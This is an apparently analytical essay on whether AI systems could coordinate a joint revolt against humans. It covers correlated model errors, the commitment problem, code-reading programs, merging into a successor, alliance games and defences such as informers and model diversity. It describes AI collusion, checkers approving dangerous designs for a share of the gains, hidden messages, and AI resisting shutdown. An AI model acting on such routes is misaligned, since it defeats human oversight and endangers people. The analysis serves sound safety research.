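In 2023, Paulson asked why anyone expects AI systems to coordinate well, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment. He imagined that, instead of training language models, companies had scanned the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann and were running billions of copies on servers around the world. He asked what would happen if the copies thought it would be better if they were in charge, and said he wasn't sure himself.

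Paulson answered that the copies would not decide anything as a group, since cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself isn't trivial. Paulson expected the copies' loyalties, like those of other AI systems, to divide among the humans they worked for.

Copies of von Neumann would plausibly grow apart, since he had a career, friends and a strong interest in his own survival. A copy that spent five years working at a hospital would acquire memories and friendships that a copy at a bank did not have. Present AI models have less opportunity to grow apart. Many instances run for an hour or a day and then stop, and the next one starts again from the same parameters. Copies of an AI model may become more like copies of von Neumann if companies give agents long memories and permanent jobs.

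The analogy leaves out how different the copies' instructions are. The von Neumanns would all remember being the same man, while an AI instance may have little context beyond its current task. An instance checking tax returns and one writing a children's story have the same parameters but work from different text, so they may behave differently even if every copy would make the same choice in the same circumstances. A copy with access to a bank's computers might see an opportunity that a copy answering questions about train times would never consider.

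A large group of copies can behave predictably even if each copy's choice is random. If each of a million copies has an independent 10% chance of joining a revolt, the number that join will almost certainly be within a thousand of 100,000. Differences in circumstances don't average out as reliably, because the same event can affect many copies at once. For example, a company might change the instructions of every agent it runs on the same morning.

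A copy may also have no idea how many others agree with it, but it can learn something from its own inclination. Suppose it starts out thinking that any share of the copies, from none to all, is equally likely to want to join, so on average it expects half of them to. If it then finds that it wants to join, it expects two-thirds to, and the chance that at least a fraction θ want to join rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ². With c at 0.6, attacking is worthwhile against regimes with strengths up to about 0.63, as long as the copies that want to join expect one another to go ahead.

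But that calculation treats the copy as a typical member of the group. If it wants to rebel because a user has spent an hour urging it to, its inclination is poor evidence about copies that haven't had that conversation. It might also suspect that its developer has staged the situation to test it. In a test, there would be no revolt for the other copies to join, so their inclinations would hardly matter.

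### How alike different models are

The number of parties that would have to agree depends partly on whether models from different companies also tend to make the same choices. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing the models' mistakes. Two good models will often agree because both are right, but when they make the same mistake, they probably have something else in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87%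 of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. If this trend continues, the best models could become more similar as they improve.

Later studies of specialised subjects have also found a lot of overlap in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

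Forecasting is closer to what a plotter has to do, which is judge how likely a plan is to work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The result was almost the same without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

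By a standard statistical formula, n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three people with an average correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The three AI models are worth about 1.2, so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one.

The correlation is lower in some other tests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Across 15 open-weight models, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Another type of classifier gave 0.42 and 0.35. These figures are far below 0.77, so models evidently resemble one another more on some tasks than others. But two models accepted the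 same false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9% of the time) as when they came from the same family (9.8%).

Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wu and others, which ran a single model repeatedly and found that the code it wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, even when the researchers changed the prompt or the amount of randomness. This suggests that wording prompts differently may not be enough to make copies behave independently, though writing code is very different from deciding whether to rebel.

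None of these studies measured the models' goals. Models can make the same mistakes without sharing goals, just as two chess players who have read the same books may overlook the same move while trying to beat each other. A correlation of 0.77 between two models' forecasting errors also doesn't mean that they have a 77% chance of making the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

Similar judgement could even make a joint revolt less likely to succeed. If all the models overestimated their chances, they might attack together and fail, without a more cautious model to warn them. If they all judged their chances correctly, they might recognise the same opportunity without communicating, but models from rival companies could still disagree about what to do with the world after taking over.

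## How AI systems with different goals could reach agreements

Models from rival companies could have very different goals and still rebel together if they agreed beforehand how to divide what they won. People often make deals like this, but they can usually rely on courts to enforce them. AI systems plotting against humans couldn't, so each would need some other reason to believe that its partner would keep its word once it no longer needed an ally.

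### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*, and they use it to explain wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, will divide a stake worth 1 next year. Either can start a war today, which would destroy 0.1 of the stake and leave the rest to the winner. Each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to each. Both would prefer a peaceful, even split, which is worth 0.5 to each.

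Now suppose both know that B will soon have a large new data centre, which will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.9 by next year. War will then be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to B, so B won't accept less. This leaves at most 0.19 for A, which can get 0.45 by fighting today, so A attacks. B would promise A half the stake to prevent this, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because next year B will be strong enough to demand more.

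At this level of destruction, A attacks whenever it expects B's chance of winning to rise above about 61%. More destructive wars are easier to avoid. If war destroyed more than about 29% of the stake, A could get more from the best deal available next year than from fighting now, even if B's chance of winning were to rise to 90%.

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave a similar example in an online discussion. One country has a 90% chance of conquering another, and a war would cost each $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, so the weaker country's risk of conquest would rise from 90% to 99%. Dai thought enforcing deals was usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than agreeing on the terms.

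Agreements could be even harder to enforce among AI systems. Another participant pointed out that people have bodies, which makes it difficult for them to hide from punishment. A program that can copy itself anywhere might break a deal and disappear.

AI systems that revolted together would have to trust each other after they won. If one system expects another to be far stronger by then, it can count on only a small share of the gains and may prefer to keep working for humans. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems with different goals would unite, unless they can make binding commitments in ways that humans can't.

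### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one way for players with different goals to reach an agreement. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each write a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program follows the rule "cooperate if your code equals mine, and otherwise defect".

Suppose the points are the same as for the two copies sharing a processor. If both players submit this program, they get 3 points each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a stable outcome among agents that can read one another's decision procedures and condition their actions on them. In the ordinary game, a player can gain by defecting because the other player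 finds out only after choosing.

B could use such a program to reassure A. If B's code required B to give A half the stake next year, A could check the code instead of trusting B's word. But A would also have to be sure that B couldn't replace the code later and hadn't hidden a backup copy of itself without that requirement.

Tennenholtz's rule is very fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't affect its behavior, makes the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The rule could work for exact copies of one model, but not for models from two companies, or even for a model and its updated version.

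A program could instead simulate the other one to predict what it will do. But if both do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed having each program skip the simulation and cooperate in a small, random share of cases, so that the chain eventually ends.

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. But a result from logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. It applies to any statement for which a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", and it guarantees that the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

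1. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both will find it.
2. Each will then cooperate, because that is its rule.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so both find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements.

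The simplest version of the argument lets the programs search for proofs without limit. Critch proved that programs that only consider proofs up to a certain length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. But such a search would still take far too long in practice. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what programs of this kind would do by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches. This took about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics.

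Ordinary programs have done badly at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that received their opponents' code. The top three programs ignored that code and played randomly.

### When the reading is imperfect

AI systems will usually have only partial information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs, each of which received a probability estimate of which program it was facing. They measured transparency from 0, where the estimate gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where it identified the opponent with certainty. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if its estimate gave at least an 80% chance that its opponent was a type it would cooperate with.

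Small changes in transparency could make a large difference. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 0.48, full cooperation also became stable, and every simulated population ended up there. Programs with a caution of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.07 or 0.14, depending on the kind of information they received, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds mean little outside this small set of programs, but the results suggest that AI systems could collude without reading each other perfectly, and that overseers might prevent collusion by hiding only some of the information.

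Information about an AI system makes agreement easier only if it reveals how the system will behave. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if they had seen nothing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both then defect. Ordinary testing has this weakness, since system B could recognise system A's trial deals, keep its promises in all of them and then break its promise in the real one.

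Language models offer a more practical way to predict an opponent's behavior, because they can judge what a program will probably do without a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models make such predictions. They collected 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies and 84% of the time when they also scrambled every other name in the code.

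To estimate whether this would be accurate enough to support a deal, we can assume that each player cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. The arithmetic is then the same as for correlated copies, so cooperating earns more points on average than defecting if the predictions are right more than about 71% of the time. At 88% accuracy, a cooperator averages 2.6 points and a defector 1.5.

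This estimate is probably too optimistic, since most of the 239 programs were not trying to fool a reader. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and told some of them to deceive their opponents. The deceptive programs took a few points from the cooperative ones. The programs relied heavily on reading each other's code only in the first round. After that, the models mostly adapted to what the opponent had done, as people do.

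Glass had players write their strategies in English instead of code. In each round, one player could share a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model decided which choice that player's strategy implied, given the other player's strategy. The best of the nine strategies was to share only with players that would share with it. Always keeping the money came last, and always sharing came second to last. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings, and their decisions matched the first model's about 97% of the time.

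So models can tell a conditional promise from an unconditional one, and they interpret such promises fairly consistently. But no player in Glass's game could break a promise, because the judge applied each document as written. *CoopEval* (2026) tests models on contracts and mediators that they propose and vote on themselves, and its rules also make the chosen arrangement binding. Two AI systems plotting a revolt would have nobody to enforce their agreement.

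AI systems might also trust each other too easily. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that when models read another model's reasoning, they consistently judged it to be very similar to their own. A model that overestimated the similarity could expect its partner to keep an agreement that the partner planned to break.

### Merging into one successor

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AI systems could merge to avoid having to trust each other for years. Dai compared them to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining, enforcing contracts and guessing what the other side is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to deal with employees and managers who pursue their own interests.

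AI systems might be able to merge without that drawback. They could build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. Each would need to check the successor only once, while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI was running, since both sides could watch the construction from the start.

To see what the weights do, suppose the successor spends a share x of its resources on A's goal and the rest on B's, and gives A's goal a weight of w. If each goal has diminishing returns, so that its value is the square root of what the successor spends on it, the successor maximises

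w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x)

The best division satisfies x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))², where x is the share of resources that goes to A's goal and w is the weight on that goal. Equal weights give each goal half the resources, and a weight of 0.6 gives A's goal 69%.

Without diminishing returns, the successor would spend all its resources on whichever goal had the larger weight. The two AIs could still agree to merge by tossing a coin for the larger weight. If the value each AI gets is proportional to the resources spent on its goal, a 50% chance of all the resources is worth as much as a guaranteed half. Goals can also differ in how easy they are to achieve, and a successor might neglect the harder one, so the two AIs would have to choose the weights carefully.

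A and B could solve their commitment problem by merging into a single successor system, if they could complete the merger today. Giving their goals equal weight in the successor would give each half the stake, and B's new data centre would no longer matter because it would belong to the successor. Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Dai also considered minds that could rewrite themselves but not merge. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. The process might stop before producing a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party left to check them.

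*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) returns to the idea of merging and draws two conclusions. First, AI systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on being protected by such laws. Second, if merging makes AI systems more competitive, developers will be under pressure to build systems that can do it. A safety measure that stopped an AI from merging could therefore put it at a disadvantage. For example, an AI that lets humans shut it down would be hard to merge with one that doesn't, because the merged system could not both allow shutdown and refuse it.

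### Whether neural networks could do this

Both remedies are easiest to imagine for AI systems with readable code and explicit goals. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret fully, and it may not contain anything like a list of goals. Several people raised this objection in reply to Dai.

Dai answered that the AIs might only need to find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and wouldn't have to write their goals down as a formula. They could then build a successor to maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If some networks' values were too mixed in with everything else to separate, Dai expected those networks to lose out to ones with separable values, which could merge and so coordinate better. Dai also thought that developers, who can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution did, would favour kinds that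 were good at coordinating.

This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but it doesn't show that the first AI systems able to attempt a revolt could merge. Competition takes time to select for an ability, and companies might prefer AI systems that can't make secret deals with a competitor's AI systems. Another participant argued that selection often favours those who benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that the AI systems would have some way to ensure that cooperation was mutual, but this assumes that they will solve the commitment problem.

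Present models also face large practical obstacles. An instance working for a customer normally can't read the file containing its own parameters, let alone show it to an instance of another company's model. Any tool that could reveal whether a network would keep a promise to another AI would probably also help developers find out whether it was plotting against them, and developers could use the tool first because they have the parameters.

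Building a successor would also take a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis accepts that AI systems couldn't merge while humans were still in charge. He thinks they could agree to merge afterwards, and that this prospect would make an alliance easier to form. But A would have to worry that B would be strong enough by then to break this promise. Ruthenis acknowledges that each AI might also try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. He argues that humans sometimes manage joint projects like this, such as international treaties, so superintelligent AI systems surely could.

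One critic of the merging argument expected AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually. In that case, people would see power concentrating in groups of AI systems and could respond before any group coordinated perfectly. This depends on the early deals being visible, and a secret agreement between two models would leave much less evidence than the merger of two companies.

### Why a deal might leave humans out

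If AI systems learned to make binding deals, they might make them only with each other and not with humans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and thought the obvious outcome was that they would cooperate with each other but not with humans. His reason was that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell which of its promises are binding.

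In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines, and humans have a second AI check the designs. The second AI secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has far more to gain by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky added that human-level intelligences could not do this kind of verification, so the example doesn't apply to the systems that sceptics usually have in mind.

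Yudkowsky defended the claim later that year, after Drexler argued in a post that people could arrange even superintelligent systems to prevent collusion. Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than us can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in thinking we can make them betray one another. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he agreed that people might get relatively weak AI systems not to cooperate, but he doubted that such systems could do anything useful enough to stop somebody from building stronger ones six months later.

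That concession means that Yudkowsky and the sceptics disagree less about the first, roughly human-level systems than about later ones.

Another commenter thought that AI systems with unrelated goals had no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. Each would want as much power as it could get, so any alliance would last only until one member could overpower the rest. The commenter added that some of the AI systems would probably share some human values and could form a coalition with humans, much as the Allies united against the Axis powers. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems could gain from cooperating as long as their goals were not exact opposites.

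A third participant gave the example of two AI systems that humans might switch off. Both would rather get rid of the humans and toss a coin for the universe, because each would then have a 50% chance of getting everything instead of no chance. The commenter accepted the arithmetic but had been imagining a world in which humans could no longer switch anything off. In that world, humans are one more party with its own aims, and an AI might ally with them as readily as with another AI.

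On this view, the off switch could give AI systems a reason to unite if they all expected humans to use it on them. That reason would be weaker if humans switched off only the systems that misbehaved, because a well-behaved system would then lose by joining a plot.

Ruthenis's own argument doesn't depend on verifying code, so it could apply to AI systems closer to human level. He thinks powerful parties exclude weaker ones because they talk to each other more often, even if they have no loyalty to each other. In his story, two industrial nations that hate each other both want the land of a small tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations' diplomats meet many times to discuss borders and trade. The first nation uses the tribe member's offer as a bargaining chip, the second makes a better offer, and the two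 divide the land between them.

AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people can follow them, but companies can record everything their agents write to one another. Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to hide messages in innocent-looking text. Systems near human level might manage this too, but they would have to invent a shared code without anyone noticing.

One reader objected that companies would run an AI as a service that handles a request and then forgets it, so it would never have a chance to negotiate. That describes many uses of AI well, but it is less true of agents that keep long records of their work and send messages to other agents.

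Readers also disputed the history. One pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local peoples on both sides, and that the choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off by playing colonial powers against each other. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is evidence for his view, because European rivals agreed there on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

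### A game with three players

A simple game shows why we can't assume that the AI systems would side with each other. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, and humanity are dividing a stake, and any two of them can take everything from the third. A and B might agree to take half each. But humans could then offer A more than half, and B could respond with an offer to the humans.

| Proposed alliance | A gets | B gets | Humans get |
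|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Humans win over A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B wins over the humans | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A wins over B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The offers can go on forever, because some pair can always do better under a different division. Let a, b and h be the shares of A, B and the humans, which add up to 1. For no pair to gain by breaking away, each pair must already have everything, so a + b, b + h and a + h must each be at least 1. Adding these up gives 2(a + b + h) ≥ 3, which is impossible because the left side equals 2. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an alliance of A and B rather than one that includes humans.

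Peace among all three can be stable if fighting destroys enough of the stake. If any attack destroyed at least a third of it, no pair could do better by attacking than by accepting an equal three-way split.

In the game, the three players are equally useful allies, but Kokotajlo expected humans to become less useful over time. To include this, suppose A and B can take everything from humans without destroying any of the stake, but a war between A and B would destroy 0.1 of it. Let p be the chance that an AI with human help defeats the other AI. The expected payoff for an alliance between humans and one AI is then 0.9p of the stake.

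If 0.9p is no more than 0.5, an equal split between A and B is stable, because humans couldn't tempt either AI away even by offering it all the winnings. This happens once p falls to about 56%. In the original game, p was 100% because human help made victory certain, and it would be 50% if human help made no difference. A and B could therefore safely exclude humans while human help was still slightly useful. If war were more destructive and destroyed 30% of the stake, the AI–AI alliance would become stable sooner, once p fell to 71%.

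Kokotajlo's argument therefore holds in this version of the game, but only after AI systems have become much more powerful than humans. While humans still control the chips, the electricity and the training of new models, an AI with human support should have a large advantage over one without it. The game also leaves out the possibility that a model could prefer the human side because training had given it some human values.

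The offers would also stop if two of the players could make a binding deal. The outcome might then depend on which pair did so first. Two AI systems might do it by reading each other's code or merging. Humans can use contracts and courts to make deals binding, but an AI might doubt that its developer would honour a bargain when the developer could retrain it instead.

Humans would find it even harder to trust the AI, because they are in A's position in the first example. If they expect AI systems to be much stronger next year, they have little reason to rely on a promise to look after them unless something makes the AI keep it. A could only fight or hope for the best, but humans can also try to train the AI to want to keep its promise. They have to do this while they can still check whether the training worked.

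## How informers, diversity and property rights could prevent a joint revolt

Two AI systems that could make a binding deal would still have to find each other, settle the terms and keep humans from noticing until they were ready. Any other system they approached might report them or refuse to join, and some might prefer the existing order because they benefited from it. People have therefore looked for ways to make such plots harder to carry out and to give AI systems less reason to join them.

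### Drexler's conditions

Developers could use AI systems to check one another's work, but sceptics object that the checkers might side with the systems they check. Drexler replied in his 2019 report that *collusion*, in which agents cooperate against the wishes of those they are meant to serve, is fragile. He listed five conditions that help collusion, each paired with an opposite that disrupts it. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adds a sixth pair, about communication.

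| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many |
| Defectors | The plot can succeed without them | The plot fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two agents can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Dealings | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with mostly hidden actions |
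| Knowledge | All of the above is common knowledge | Agents know little about their shared situation |

Each additional recruit is another chance for the plan to leak, and free riding is worse in large groups. A *defector* is a member who abandons or reports a joint effort. How much damage a defector does by leaving depends on how many members the plan needs. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 90% chance of going through with a plot. A plot that needs all ten has about a 35% chance of getting them, while a plot that needs any seven has about a 99% chance.

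Similar agents can predict what their partners will do and have less to argue about, while agents with opposed goals may gain by exposing each other. If agents can't communicate freely, they have to guess at each other's intentions or go through an intermediary, as the web-searching and code-writing agents in the investment firm would.

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, one can punish the other's betrayal later. Suppose the two copies that use the same processor get 3 points each if both share it and 1 each if both grab it, and a copy that grabs while the other shares gets 5. If each stops sharing for good once the other grabs, and each round has probability δ of leading to another, then always sharing earns an expected 3/(1 − δ) points, while grabbing now earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. But agents can't carry out this threat if they forget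 each round or can't see what their partner did.

Common knowledge matters for the same reason as in the regime-change game, where rebels who would have won together stayed home because they couldn't count on each other.

Drexler thought ordinary commercial reasons would often lead developers to choose the conditions that disrupt collusion. Several different systems competing to answer a question will produce better answers than one, a variety of critics will catch more mistakes, and a model that treats each problem afresh gives more consistent results. He concluded that adding more untrustworthy systems could make the whole more trustworthy. According to the 2025 essay, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

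Drexler also considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated, infer that others like themselves exist and collude through reasoning alone, without any contact. He answered that such systems would also infer that different systems exist, including judges and competitors, and would see that deception was risky. This reply works only if the other systems really are different, but models from different companies have often made the same mistakes.

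His argument is also about systems that answer questions. Agents that work on long projects keep records, send messages and see the results of one another's work, so they meet more of the conditions that help collusion. A company that runs a million copies of one model has many agents but little diversity. The 2019 report stated that collusion becomes less likely to succeed as the number of actors grows, while the 2025 essay claims only that larger numbers *can* make it harder.

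The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, also recommends building AI systems with varied designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people face a man with six bullets. They could easily overpower him, but only if they coordinate.

### The odds that nobody informs

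If *n* agents know about a plot and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Agents who know | *q* = 0.01% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 1,200 | 89% | 30% | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

If one agent in a thousand would inform, a plot among 20 agents is very likely to stay secret, but one among 1,200 will probably leak. The odds of a leak are even at about 700 agents. If AI systems are numerous, then, a plot involving many of them would be hard to keep secret, even among copies of a model that almost never informs.

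This safeguard works only if agents report the plot. An agent that merely refuses to take part, as some of OpenAI's agents did during a break-in at another AI company in July 2026, keeps the plot secret. Plotters can also tell fewer agents, as Nat Turner did, if a small group is enough to carry out their plan.

The calculation also assumes that the agents decide independently. If all 1,200 are copies that decide exactly alike, either all of them report the plot or none do. With *q* at 0.1%, the plot would then have a 99.9% chance of staying secret, whether there were 1,200 copies or a million. If the plot involved three models that decided independently of each other, with all copies of each model deciding alike, the chance would be 99.7%.

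Copies that choose their words partly at random won't be this uniform, but even a much weaker correlation makes the calculation wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's training has left it unwilling ever to inform, and a 10% chance that each copy will inform 1% of the time. The average probability of informing is still 0.1%, but a plot among 1,200 copies now has a 90% chance of staying secret, because that is the chance that none of them would ever inform. If the copies decided independently, it would be 30%.

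Diversity makes secrecy less likely in this case. If the 1,200 agents were 120 copies each of ten models, and each model independently had the same 10% chance of being the informing kind, the chance of secrecy would fall to 48%. If the ten models had all learned from similar data and similar training methods, they might act like far fewer than ten independent models, and the chance of secrecy would fall less.

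If developers could train a model to report plots reliably, the correlation between its copies' behavior would help humans. Every copy would be an informer, so a plot would fail as soon as it reached one of them. The number of agents therefore matters less than what training has made them willing to do and how sure developers can be of that.

Governments have often tried to raise *q*, the chance that any one conspirator informs, by rewarding informers. Virginia, for example, bought the freedom of the two men who betrayed Gabriel's revolt. In the simple calculation, raising *q* from 0.1% to 1% would cut the chance that all 20 agents stay silent from 98% to 82%. But it is hard to reward an AI that can't own anything, or to punish one that expects its developer to retrain it anyway.

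### Hanson's case for law

Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care less about what AI systems want and more about whether they obey the law. He thought both his students and experts at a workshop had missed this point. Most of the students told him they wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived, while the experts accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values.

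Hanson compared deciding what kind of robots to want to choosing a country to move to. People would want a place where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence. Few would look for a country whose inhabitants were short and sickly, or consult a survey of their values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, he reasoned, we should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable, law-abiding robots make good trading partners.

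Later, when robots are far more capable, humans will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, with few skills to sell and a need for the locals to respect their savings. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably if the law that protected them also kept the peace among the robots, since the robots would then have their own reasons to preserve it.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes this passage and rejects it. Dai thought that AI systems that could merge would not need law among themselves, so trying to carry our institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. Dai added that even if many humans survived in retirement, most of the future's potential value would probably be lost.

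One of Hanson's readers asked why, if we can build robots that value obedience to the law, we shouldn't give them other good values too. The challenge is fair if Hanson needs robots to be law-abiding by nature. He could answer that they only need to benefit from obeying the law, but then someone has to be strong enough to punish them when they disobey. On this point, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AI systems have most of the hard power.

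A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by comparing AI systems to smart people. The commenter argued that smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but have never formed an army because they don't think of themselves as a group and their interests differ. Another commenter replied that the result might be just as bad for humans even if AI systems didn't unite.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

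Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that existing law puts humans and misaligned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI system is its developer's property. If, for example, its goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or reprogram it. The AI can expect this, so it has an incentive to resist, which gives humans more reason to act against it. Each side does best by trying to disable the other first, although both would prefer peace.

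They reject two remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment would hardly deter them, since they already expect humans to shut them down. A promise not to shut them down arbitrarily isn't credible, because humans might break it as AI systems became more capable. A right against arbitrary shutdown also helps one side about as much as it harms the other, so it may not be enough to change how either behaves.

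Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals, and property rights would let it keep what it earned. A contract could not stop humans and AIs from destroying each other, since the side that was destroyed could not sue. But a long series of ordinary trades would make both sides richer, and each would lose its future gains by attacking. They think AI systems probably don't need the right to vote.

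Trade could change the incentives in the processor example, where peace is worth 3 points to each side, a surprise attack 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict 1 to each. If each side expects another 4 points from future trade when both stay peaceful, peace is worth 7, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. However, war is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting, which gets it 1 point instead of 0.

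*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a similar condition for peace. Peace can be stable if the AI would gain less from seizing control than from cooperating. Otherwise, the only stable outcome is conflict.

This works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to sell for longer than most people expect, even if AI becomes better at everything. For example, suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and can inspect a laboratory in six minutes when a human takes an hour. Doing the inspection would cost the AI $100 in lost earnings, so it gains by paying a human $50 to do it.

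This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the AI could run another copy for those six minutes by renting $5 of computing power, it would not pay a human $50. Human labour would keep its value only while computing power was expensive enough, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling very quickly.

### Why humans and AI systems might fail to agree

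In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is less hopeful about bargains between humans and AI systems. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they agree on each side's chances of winning, there is always some division that both should prefer to war. But they may disagree. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the stake, humans think they have an 80% chance of winning, and the AI systems think they have a 60% chance. Humans will demand at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the stake, and the AI systems at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These demands add up to 1.12, so no division satisfies both.

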